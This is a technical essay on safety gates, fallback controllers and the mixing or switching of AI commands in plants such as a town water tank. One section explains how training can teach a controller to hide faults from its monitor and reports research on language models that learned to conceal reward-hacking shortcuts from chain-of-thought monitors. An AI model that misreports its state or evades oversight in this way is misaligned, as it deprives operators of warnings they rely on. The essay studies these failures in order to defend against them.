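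*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and places the responsibility on people's decisions and failures to act. That is fair, since the computer staff received automatic pages when the servers failed and did not notify the operators. The Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, likewise blames FirstEnergy for having no procedures to keep operators aware of the state of their monitoring tools. A gate that detects a failed monitor is of little use if it alerts only the IT department.

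### Monitors that fail together

The usual protection against an unreliable monitor is to add a second one. If each misses 5% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them.

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as a sensor that both of them read. Let q be the share of dangerous commands that each monitor misses and β the fraction of those misses with a shared cause. Then, to a close approximation,

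chance that both miss = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

With q = 5% and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.5% and the independent part is 0.045² ≈ 0.2%, for a total of about 0.7%. The second monitor still helps a great deal, but nearly three times as many dangerous commands get past the pair as would if the monitors failed independently (0.05² = 0.25%).

The formula can also guide spending.

| Change to the two monitors | Both miss |
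|---|---|
| None | 0.70% |
| Add a third monitor that has the same shared cause | 0.51% |
| Halve the fraction of misses with a shared cause | 0.48% |
| Halve each monitor's misses, with β unchanged | 0.30% |
| Remove the shared cause, with each monitor still missing 5% | 0.25% |

A third monitor can't bring the figure below 0.5%, because the shared cause makes all three fail at once. On Ariane 501, a third inertial unit with the same software would presumably have shut down with the other two.

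For the tank, shared causes include the level sensor, the power supply, the network switch, the clock and the engineers' assumptions. If the same person configures both monitors with a valve closing time of 60 seconds, both will be wrong once the valve wears.

Difficult conditions can have the same effect even if the monitors have no parts in common. Suppose that nine in ten dangerous commands occur in ordinary conditions, where each monitor misses 1%, and one in ten occurs during an unusual drought, where each misses 41%. Each monitor still misses 5% overall. But even if their mistakes are independent within each kind of condition, both miss

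0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7%

of dangerous commands, almost seven times the figure from simple multiplication. A self-report and a plant monitor that both do badly during distribution shift are therefore a weaker pair than their separate test results suggest. Engineers should measure how often the two miss the same event, and do so in unusual conditions.

### Why an untested monitor decays

A monitor that seldom has to act can be broken for years without anyone noticing, so its reliability depends on how often someone tests it. For example, a jammed inlet valve on a tank soon shows up in the water level, but a jammed high-level switch has no effect until the water reaches it.

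Suppose the monitor fails at a constant rate λ, and a test every T years finds and repairs any fault. The chance that the monitor is dead is zero just after a test and grows to about λT just before the next one. The average over the interval is half of that:

average probability of failure ≈ λT / 2.

Take a monitor that fails once every ten years on average, so that λ is 0.1 a year.

| Test interval | Average chance that the monitor is dead |
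|---|---|
| One year | 5% |
| One month | 0.4% |
| One day | 0.014% |

Engineers would have to test this monitor at least every ten weeks or so to stay below the level 2 limit of one failure in a hundred demands. The approximation works only when λT is small. Without tests, the exact chance that the monitor has failed is 63% after ten years and 86% after twenty.

If engineers test two such monitors once a year on the same day, the chance that both have failed is highest just before the next test and averages 0.33%. Testing them six months apart lowers the average to 0.21% without adding any tests.

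These figures assume that a test finds every fault. If the monthly test finds only 90% of them, the other 10% accumulate until someone replaces the monitor. If that happens after ten years, the undetected faults alone give an average failure probability of about 5%, so the monthly test is no better than a complete test once a year. FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics were an incomplete test of this kind.

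Software can stop working when something around it changes, even though it doesn't wear out like a switch. A technician might replace a sensor with one that reports in different units, an update might alter a message format, or someone might disable an alarm during maintenance and forget to enable it again. A constant failure rate describes such events only roughly. Engineers should test a software monitor after every change to the plant or the controller, as well as on a schedule. Software has the advantage that testing it automatically every day takes almost no effort.

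### Training that discourages warnings

A network that learns by trial and error shifts towards outputs that earned more reward. If a warning causes the gate to withhold a command, and a withheld command earns less, training can suppress the warning. This requires no intention to deceive, because the learning algorithm simply makes outputs that happened to report "healthy" more common when they score better.

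Suppose the tank's controller trains in a simulator with a gate in place, and one network produces both the command and the report. A good command that the gate carries out saves $20. A withheld command saves nothing. If p is the chance that the command is bad and C is the cost the simulator charges for a bad one, then reporting "healthy" earns on average

(1 − p) × 20 − p × C,

and reporting "unreliable" earns zero. "Healthy" therefore pays better whenever p is below 20 / (20 + C).

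If the simulator charges the full $20,000 for an overflow, the threshold is about 0.1%. The gate should withhold the command at the same threshold, so training encourages the reports the gate needs. But if a plant monitor always closes the valve in time during training, the overflow never happens, and a bad command costs perhaps $5 in wasted pumping. The network then does best by reporting "healthy" unless the chance that its command is bad exceeds 80%.

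The plant monitor makes a false "healthy" report harmless in the simulator, so it also removes the penalty that would have taught the controller to report accurately. Phan and colleagues found a related effect on commands when their pendulum controller learned only from the commands that the gate substituted for its own. A similar remedy is for the simulator to penalize the controller for the overflow that would have happened without the plant monitor, but this works only for faults that the engineers have put into the simulator.

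Another option is to reward accurate reports directly. The network reports r, its estimate of the chance that the command is bad, and training deducts (r − outcome)² from its reward, where the outcome is 1 for a bad command and 0 for a good one. The average deduction is smallest when r equals the true chance. If that chance is 30%, the average deduction is 0.21 points for reporting 0.3 and 0.30 for reporting 0. The network therefore gains only 0.09 points by being accurate. If reporting 0 also keeps the gate from blocking a command that earns more than that, the network still learns to report 0.

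Google found an analogous effect in a language model. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, had accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common.

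If the shortcuts also increased by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the 100 and 80 of the 126, so the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was improving slightly.

In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was one small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Written reasoning also differs from a status report, and the penalty acted directly on the text, whereas a withheld command would affect the report only indirectly. The case shows that training can make a model's written account of its behavior stop matching what it does, but how strongly this would happen in a valve controller is unknown.

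Developers can also apply this kind of pressure without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of a model's written reasoning to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models.

Reports from agents built on language models will probably become harder to trust. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research indicating that learning by trial and error could increase a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. It also predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through that reasoning, though its measures are imperfect. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security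 Institute, reaches a similar view. It draws on the institute's own tests of models before release and reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A waterworks shouldn't assume that a language model's written explanation of a command will become a better safeguard as the model improves.

### Protecting the report

The best solution to the training problem is to compute the report outside the trained policy (the network that learned to choose commands), in code that training doesn't change. The gate can check for "constrained" by comparing the command with the valve's limits, and for "unstable" by using the commands it has stored. A separate program can check the inputs for missing or frozen readings.

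This reply excludes fewer signals than it seems to, because a signal can come from the controller without coming from its policy. When an optimiser finds no command that meets all its requirements, ordinary code produces the "infeasible" result and can write it directly into the report. BCOOLER's ten networks were trained to predict sensor readings, so they lost no reward when they disagreed more. Many of the useful signals from inside a controller can therefore reach the gate without passing through an output that training could distort.

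A detector that reads the policy's internal values is more exposed. It needs a fresh test after each retraining, and if alarms reduce the policy's reward, training may lead the policy towards internal values that the detector doesn't flag. A similar concern applies when one network produces both the command and the report. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, found that penalising a model for mentioning a cheat in its final output can also make it mention the cheat less in its reasoning. Leaving the report out of the reward may therefore not be enough if the report comes from the same weights as something that the reward does cover.

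Engineers can inadvertently select for under-reporting when they choose between controllers. If they train ten and pick the one that raised the fewest warnings, it may be the best controller, or it may be failing to report faults. They can find out by testing all ten with the same faults and rejecting any that fail to warn.

Reports should be authenticated so that the gate can detect tampering. The reporting program and the gate share a secret key, which the program uses to calculate a short code from each message. If someone without the key changes the message, the code no longer matches and the gate rejects the message. The code should also cover the command identifier and expiry time, so that an intruder can't reuse an old "healthy" report for a new command.

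Plants can't rely on a closed network to keep intruders away. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models in a laboratory test by the consulting firm Booz Allen got from a breach at the edge of a network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes, and then moved physical equipment.

Authentication proves who sent a report and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the report is true. An authentic message can contain a reading from a stuck sensor, and an intruder who controls the reporting program can send false reports with valid codes. The key therefore belongs on a different computer from the AI controller, and the plant monitor needs its own sensor and its own connection to the valve. Keys can also expire or fail to match after an update. The gate would then reject true reports, so engineers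 have to decide beforehand what the gate does in that case.

Expiry limits how long any accepted report, true or false, can influence the gate. The gate should measure a report's age with its own timer. If it relies on the sender's timestamp and the sender's clock is ten minutes fast, a report that should last one minute will appear valid for eleven.

None of these protections shows whether the report responds to a real fault, so engineers have to create faults to test it. The Ariane inquiry recommended complete tests with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as possible, including the loop from sensors to commands and back. At the waterworks, engineers could run a copy of the controller on live data and freeze its level reading at 7 m. They would measure how long the report took to change to "unreliable" and record what the gate then did. They could repeat the test with a drifting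 sensor, a delayed message, a sticking valve and a wrong key.

The controller's training should exclude some of these faults, because otherwise a learned report may detect little beyond the test faults. Each test should also extend to the valve and the operator's screen, because a correct warning is useless if it never leaves the software.

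## Whether to withhold a doubtful command or reduce its weight

Once a warning has reached the gate and passed its checks, the gate still has to decide how strongly to react. One formula covers most of the choices:

command sent = w × AI command + (1 − w) × fallback command.

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the AI controller's share of the command sent to the equipment. The gate passes the AI's command unchanged when w is 1, and withholds it and sends the fallback controller's command when w is 0. Values in between down-weight the AI's command by averaging it with the fallback's. On the morning when the outlet meter failed, the AI controller commanded an inflow of 12 and the fallback controller commanded 4, so a weight of one quarter gave an inflow of 6.

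Classical Simplex gives each command a weight of either 0 or 1, which keeps its safety proof short. Supporters of mixing commands think this discards useful ones and jolts the equipment.

### When a compromise costs less

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the morning rush is coming. The right inflow is 12 if it comes and 4 if it doesn't. The table shows how far each choice is from the right inflow on average.

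| Inflow sent | Average miss | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (w = 1) | 2.4 | 19.2 |
| 9.6 (w = 0.7) | 3.4 | 13.4 |
| 4 (w = 0) | 5.6 | 44.8 |

If the damage from an error grows in proportion to its size, the gate should use whichever controller is more likely to be right. If the damage grows with the square of the error, the best weight for the AI's command is the probability that the AI is right, here 0.7. Mixing the commands therefore suits plants where two small errors do less damage than one large one, as is often true of energy use or comfort.

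An overflow does no harm until the water reaches the top, so neither column describes it. To prevent one, the gate needs a limit on the command. At 9 m, the safety filter capped the inflow at 10, which allows a weight of up to 0.75. The gate has to apply the cap to the mixture it is about to send, because a mixture can be unsafe even when the fallback command is safe. If both commands satisfy the filter's barrier condition, though, every mixture of them does too, because the condition is linear in the command.

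### A model car with two drivers

In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) object to sudden switching between controllers because some systems react badly to it. They cite earlier work on pacemakers, where a change of controller could make the patient's heart rate jump from 65 to 120 beats a minute and cause dizziness.

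One test of mixing commands used a one-tenth-scale car that drove itself round an indoor track. A neural network turned camera images into a steering angle. A second controller found the lane markings with conventional image processing and output a steering angle of 30° left, 30° right or straight ahead. The car used a weighted average of the two angles.

The team found the weights by reinforcement learning (trial and error), not from a self-report. The reward rose with speed and fell when the lane markings left the camera's view. The network ended up with 95% of the weight on straights, 85% near bends and 80% in bends.

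The mixture left the track 60% less often than the network alone and drove faster on average, at about 0.4 m/s. At 0.65 m/s, the highest speed in the test, it left the track three times in ten laps. Another version applied fixed weights of 80% and 20% whenever the two controllers disagreed by more than a set amount. It also beat both controllers at low speeds.

The experiment is decent evidence that averaging can help, but it didn't test switching between the controllers, so it can't show that mixing is better than switching. The second controller was also a poor fallback, since at 0.65 m/s it left the track ten times in the bends, against eight for the network. The gain probably came from averaging two estimates whose errors partly cancelled.

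Running both controllers also slowed each decision to 130 milliseconds on average, compared with about 80 for either controller alone. The team calculated the highest safe speed by dividing 9 cm, the distance the car needs to turn in time, by the decision time. The car could therefore go no faster than 0.69 m/s with the mixture, but could reach 1.1 m/s with a single controller if that controller steered well enough.

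Ramakrishna and colleagues restrict the method to limits that a system may break at a penalty, such as a line on a laboratory track that a wheel might cross. The method therefore doesn't cover the top of the town's tank.

### Two stable controllers, one unstable mixture

Mixing has a more basic problem, which arises even when the fallback is good. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* that two controllers that each stabilise a plant on their own can destabilise it when mixed.

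A small artificial plant shows how. Its state is two numbers, x1 and x2, and the target is (0, 0). At each step, the controller's command becomes the next state.

- Controller A commands (3 × x2, 0).
- Controller B commands (0, 3 × x1).

Either controller alone takes the plant from (1, 1) to (0, 0) in two steps, A through (3, 0) and B through (0, 3). Averaging their commands gives (1.5 × x2, 1.5 × x1), which takes the plant from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) and then to (2.25, 2.25). After ten steps, both coordinates exceed 50.

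Each controller temporarily increases one error in the process of removing both, but a system that follows the average of their commands keeps repeating the first half of each manoeuvre and never reaches the second.

The weight strongly affects how the state changes. If A's weight is w, the state changes by a factor of 9w(1 − w) every two steps.

| A's share | Change every two steps |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Reaches the target |
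| 0.1 or 0.9 | × 0.81 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | × 1.69 |
| 0.5 | × 2.25 |

Any share between about 13% and 87% makes the plant unstable, so an engineer who tested a 10% share and found it safe could wrongly conclude that 25% is also safe.

The theorem covers plants with a linear model, at least two state variables and as many independent commands as state variables. For any fixed weight strictly between 0 and 1, and nearly any first linear controller, there is a second linear controller that works alone but fails when mixed with the first. Testing each controller separately therefore doesn't show whether the mixture works, although the theorem doesn't imply that most pairs fail.

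Li and colleagues make an exception only for a first controller that reaches the target in a single step. The exception should also cover a first controller that shrinks every state variable by the same factor at each step, because its mixture with any stabilising linear controller is stable too. Their proof leaves that case out. Engineers could aim for this uniform shrinking in a fallback controller if the plant has enough actuators to allow it.

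The town's tank has one state variable, its level, so it is safe from this effect. If one controller halves the error in a given time and the other cuts it by a tenth, a mixture cuts it by an amount in between. For the tank with the five-minute inlet pipe, the state also includes the water already in the pipe. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because there is still only one valve, but engineers would need to analyse or test the mixture there too.

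Mixing commands can also make the equipment settle in a state that neither controller was targeting. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why mixing is hard to certify, along with commands that cancel each other out. Suppose the AI controller is holding the tank at 9.5 m before the rush, the fallback controller has a target of 8 m, and both react equally strongly to an error. With equal weights, the level settles at 8.75 m. That is harmless in a tank, but if a robot's two controllers steer around opposite sides of a pallet, averaging their commands sends the robot straight into it.

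### Switching back and forth

Switching can also be unsafe. If the gate in the artificial plant alternates between A and B, the state goes from (1, 1) to (3, 0), (0, 9), (27, 0) and (0, 81). Its larger component triples at every step, faster than it grows when A and B are averaged.

The gate can solve this problem by staying with one controller for at least two steps, because either controller succeeds if it runs that long. Engineers call this a minimum dwell time. A controller may make things worse before it makes them better, so the gate must give it time to finish.

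A gate can't guarantee the AI controller a minimum time in charge, because it may have to interrupt that controller at any moment, but it can keep the fallback controller in charge for a minimum time. This is enough in the artificial plant. If A is the AI controller and the gate interrupts it after one step, the fallback, B, takes the plant from (3, 0) to (0, 9) and then to (0, 0). RADICS used the same one-sided rule when it kept the traffic timer in charge for at least 60 seconds.

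The waiting time has to suit the plant. On the tank with the long inlet pipe, the fallback controller's first command has no effect on the level for five minutes, so a one-minute wait would end before anyone could tell whether the fallback was working.

### A weight that only falls

Li and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps some of the benefits of mixing. The weight on the AI's commands starts at 1 and falls at every step by at least a fixed amount, or by more if recent data suggest that the commands don't fit the way the plant behaves. It stops falling if the plant reaches its target. Otherwise it falls to zero, leaving the fallback controller fully in charge. The weight therefore can't stay for long at a value that keeps the plant off target.

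They proved that the plant then settles, however bad the AI controller is, under two main assumptions. The fallback controller must stabilise a known linear model of the plant, and any behaviour the model leaves out must be small. For example, suppose a plant has one state variable, and the fallback controller removes 20% of the error at each step by commanding half the error in the opposite direction. The omitted behaviour must then respond to changes in the state and command with a strength of no more than 0.2 / 1.5, or about 0.13. Real plants with sticking valves or sudden changes of flow may well exceed that limit.

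If the weight on the AI's commands falls slowly, the plant benefits more from a good AI controller but takes longer to recover from a bad one. The performance guarantee, unlike the stability guarantee, holds only if the AI's commands are close to the best possible.

A plant that eventually settles can still develop large errors first. In the artificial plant, reducing the command's weight from 1 by 0.1 a step lets one of the errors grow to about 21 before the plant reaches its target. Switching to the fallback immediately after the first step would have limited the peak to 9.

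The same problem occurs in the tank, where the water level has a hard limit. Suppose the level is 9 m, the town draws 5 and the AI controller keeps commanding 12. If the gate cuts the weight by 0.1 a minute, the level peaks just below 9.65 m, but at 0.05 a minute the tank overflows in about ten minutes. Both cases would be stable under the theorem, because it doesn't include the tank's maximum level. A gate that reduces the weight therefore still needs a plant monitor as a backup.

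Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of five electric-vehicle chargers, using records from a real garage. They trained a neural network on data from May to August 2019. The pandemic then changed when people came to charge, so this is a rare test on a naturally occurring distribution shift. The reward combined the energy delivered, its cost and any unfinished charging.

| Test period | Network alone | Falling weight | Difference |
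|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 | −7% |
| February to May 2020 | 766 | 840 | +10% |
| May to August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 | +27% |

The main text describes the first row as a match, but the 7% difference is a real penalty for protection that the chargers didn't need in 2019. The last row suggests the protection was worth that penalty. However, the results don't include the fallback controller on its own, so some or all of the gain in 2021 could have come from using the network less, and a simple switch might have done as well.

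A weight that can only fall is also a problem in a waterworks, which runs for decades. After the first bad week, the AI controller's weight would stay reduced unless somebody reset it.

### Mixing the forecasts instead

*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025), a later paper by one of the same researchers, describes a method that lets the weight recover. The method mixes the forecasts that go into a controller rather than the commands. On the morning of the failed meter, the AI forecasts a draw of 14 and the normal figure is 5. With a weight of one quarter on the AI's forecast, the mixed forecast is 7.25, and a single controller calculates the inflow from it.

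This avoids the trouble with A and B. In the linear version of the method, the weight affects only the part of the command that comes from the forecast. The part that reacts to the plant's current state is the same at every weight, so two feedback rules never act against each other. The tank's AI controller would suit the method well, since its main advantage over the fallback is forecasting demand.

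The weight rises or falls according to how wrong the two forecasts turned out to be. The controller has to wait five steps to score a five-step forecast, so the weight always reflects slightly old evidence. The commands respect the plant's limits at every weight, provided that a command that is safe under one forecast is safe under all the others the engineers consider possible. This is a strong condition, and a tank close to overflowing wouldn't meet it, because an inflow that is fine for a draw of 14 may be far too much for a draw of 5.

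In one simulated test, a robot had to follow a looping path for 200 steps. Its forecasts were perfect at first, then badly wrong in two of every five steps, then perfect again. A controller that gave the forecasts full weight became unstable. Li's method reduced their weight almost to zero during the bad period and had the lowest total penalty of the four controllers compared.

The method eventually needs the true values, and Li assumes that they arrive without error. When the outlet meter fails, the gate also stops receiving the true draw. The gate could reconstruct it from the inflow and the measured rise in the level, as in the operator's display. Until it does, the weight stays unchanged for lack of new evidence, although the forecast is now much less reliable.

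A self-report would be useful here because it could lower the weight as soon as the meter fails. None of these experiments tested that. Ramakrishna's weights came from training and Li's from past errors, so how well a controller's own report would set the weight is still unknown.

### What replaces a withheld command

A gate that withholds a command can replace it with the last value, a preset safe value or the fallback controller's command.

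| Replacement | When it works | When it fails on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | The gap lasts only a cycle or two | The valve was already too far open |
| Preset safe value | The readings are too unreliable to control anything | A closed valve leaves the town dry after an hour and a half |
| Fallback controller | Its own sensors work | The level sensor is stuck |

The gate can use the reason field in the self-report to decide how to respond. If a single message is late, the gate can keep the last value for one cycle. If an outlet meter has failed, the fallback controller can take over, but if the only level sensor has failed, the gate has to use a preset.

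Whether a preset is safe depends on how long it must last. An inflow of 5, the town's normal draw, is often better than a closed valve. If the real draw is 4, the level rises 2 cm a minute, so with the water at 9 m an operator has 50 minutes to get a new sensor working before it reaches 10 m.

A plant can also have more than one fallback controller. Jäger and colleagues gave a wheeled delivery robot two, a slow one that could recover from larger errors and a fast one that recovered sooner. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. At each step the gate predicted where the main controller's command would lead, and passed it if at least one fallback could recover from there. After taking over, the gate could switch from the slow fallback to the fast one but not back, which prevented endless switching.

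In 1,000 simulated runs with each arrangement, a fault reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The robot always stayed within 1 m of its path. When the gate took over, the robot was on average 0.44 m off its path with both fallbacks available, 0.41 m with only the slow one and 0.39 m with only the fast one. Having both therefore let the main controller deviate slightly more before the gate intervened.

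In simulation, the gate needed a lookahead of only one step, or 0.05 seconds. On the real robot, which had slipping wheels and slow motors, the same setting let the error exceed 11 m. With a lookahead of half a second, the robot stayed within the 1 m limit in all 86 interventions with a single fallback, but exceeded it three times in 43 interventions with two. Jäger and colleagues trace these failures to moments when the gate switched directly to the fast fallback. With a lookahead of 0.75 seconds, the error stayed below 0.69 m in every arrangement. The second fallback gained a few centimetres in simulation but needed a longer safety margin in practice, so it is not worth adding for most plants.

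### A smooth handover

Supporters of mixing worry about the jolt at handover, so one answer is to mix only during the handover. The gate lowers the command's weight, w, from 1 to 0 over, say, a minute, then keeps it there.

Ramping the inflow down from 12 to 4 cubic metres per minute over one minute lets in 4 cubic metres more than an immediate switch. This raises the level in the town's tank by 8 cm, so the gate has to take over at a level 8 cm lower. A large valve that needs a minute to move already smooths the change, so a ramp would only add delay. On a plant like the artificial one, the ramp should also be short, because the middle weights are the dangerous ones.

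Windup can also cause a jolt when the fallback controller takes over, if its command kept growing while the AI was in control. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, in which the idle fallback controller tracks the command the equipment is receiving, so that its first command matches the last one.

Starting the incoming controller from the last command works well for planned handovers and for returning control to the AI. In an emergency it can be wrong, because the last command may be the reason for the takeover. If the valve is wide open and the tank is at 9.65 m, the fallback controller should start by closing the valve, even if that causes a jolt.

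### When the AI gets control back

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) gives the usual condition for returning control to the AI controller, which is that the system is safe and stable again. This condition isn't enough if the controller still has the problem that caused the takeover.

Suppose the gate takes over at 9.65 m and returns control at 9.2 m, while the AI controller still wrongly predicts a rush. The gap between the two levels, called hysteresis, stops the gate from switching every few seconds. But the original fallback rule takes about 16 minutes to lower the water to 9.2 m, and the AI takes just over three to raise it again, so the cycle would repeat about 75 times a day. Mixing the AI's commands with those of the fallback rule would hide the problem without solving it.

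Jäger and colleagues return control from the fallback controller once the robot is well inside the region from which the fallback provably recovers. They tried thresholds at 80%, 90% and 100% of that region and found no systematic difference. They also argue that switching is then stable however often it happens, which would make waiting times unnecessary. Their proof covers only the fallback, so it doesn't support that conclusion for an unverified AI controller. After the handover, the gate's next check provides the protection.

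*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* offers a better principle. The AI controller should have authority only while the assumptions behind its safe behaviour hold. For the tank, the gate could ask for all of these before it returns control:

- The level is below 9.2 m.
- The outlet meter is sending fresh data, and the data agree with the change in level.
- The AI controller reports itself healthy.
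- The commands it has proposed over the past ten minutes would have passed the gate.

The fourth condition is the most informative, because it tests the controller on the present situation without letting it move the valve. The test is imperfect because the controller is proposing commands for a plant that somebody else is running. After two or three failed returns in a day, the gate should stop returning the controller to service automatically and leave the decision to a person.

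These conditions follow the asymmetric rule, since the self-report can delay a return but can't cause one by itself.

### Commands with no middle value

A circuit breaker is either open or closed and cannot safely be closed partway. For such equipment, the gate can require more evidence when a command is doubtful. It might pass a healthy controller's command to close a breaker after the normal checks, but require a second measurement and an operator's approval if the controller reports that it is unreliable.

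Opening and closing a breaker need separate rules. Closing one can energise a line that people are working on, so a doubtful command to close should usually wait. A doubtful command to open may be the right response to a fault, and withholding it could let equipment burn. Conventional protection should open the breaker during a fault regardless of the AI, which makes it safer to withhold the AI's command. A site without such protection isn't ready for an AI controller.

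Pumps that are only on or off cause a milder version of the problem. If the AI commands three pumps and the fallback commands two, a weight of one half gives two and a half. The gate has to round, and a weight that drifts around the rounding point will start and stop a pump repeatedly, although large motors can handle only a few starts an hour.

Other commands can take intermediate values but depend on one another, so they should share a single weight. For example, a burner needs enough air for its fuel. If the gate reduces the weight of the air command but not the fuel command, the resulting mixture can be dangerous even when both pairs of settings being blended are safe.

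### Which to use where

Mixing makes most sense where the plant responds slowly, small errors do little harm and a hard limit restricts the mixed command. Switching is the better default near a safety limit, because engineers can test the fallback controller by itself and know what commands the equipment will receive.

| Equipment | Response to a doubtful command | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
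| Town's tank | Down-weight, or mix the forecasts | Full takeover at 9.65 m |
| Tank with a five-minute inlet pipe | Switch to the fallback | Stay with it for well over five minutes |
| Data-centre cooling | Down-weight small changes to temperature settings | Switch near a temperature limit, and allow hours for the plant to settle |
| Variable-speed pump or motor | Switch, with a short ramp | Don't let a mixture settle at a speed where the machine vibrates |
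| Burner | Switch fuel and air together | Keep the air supply ahead of the fuel |
| Robot near an obstacle | Send a stop command | Never average two routes |
| Circuit breaker | Withhold a command to close until a second check confirms it | Independent protection that can open the breaker |
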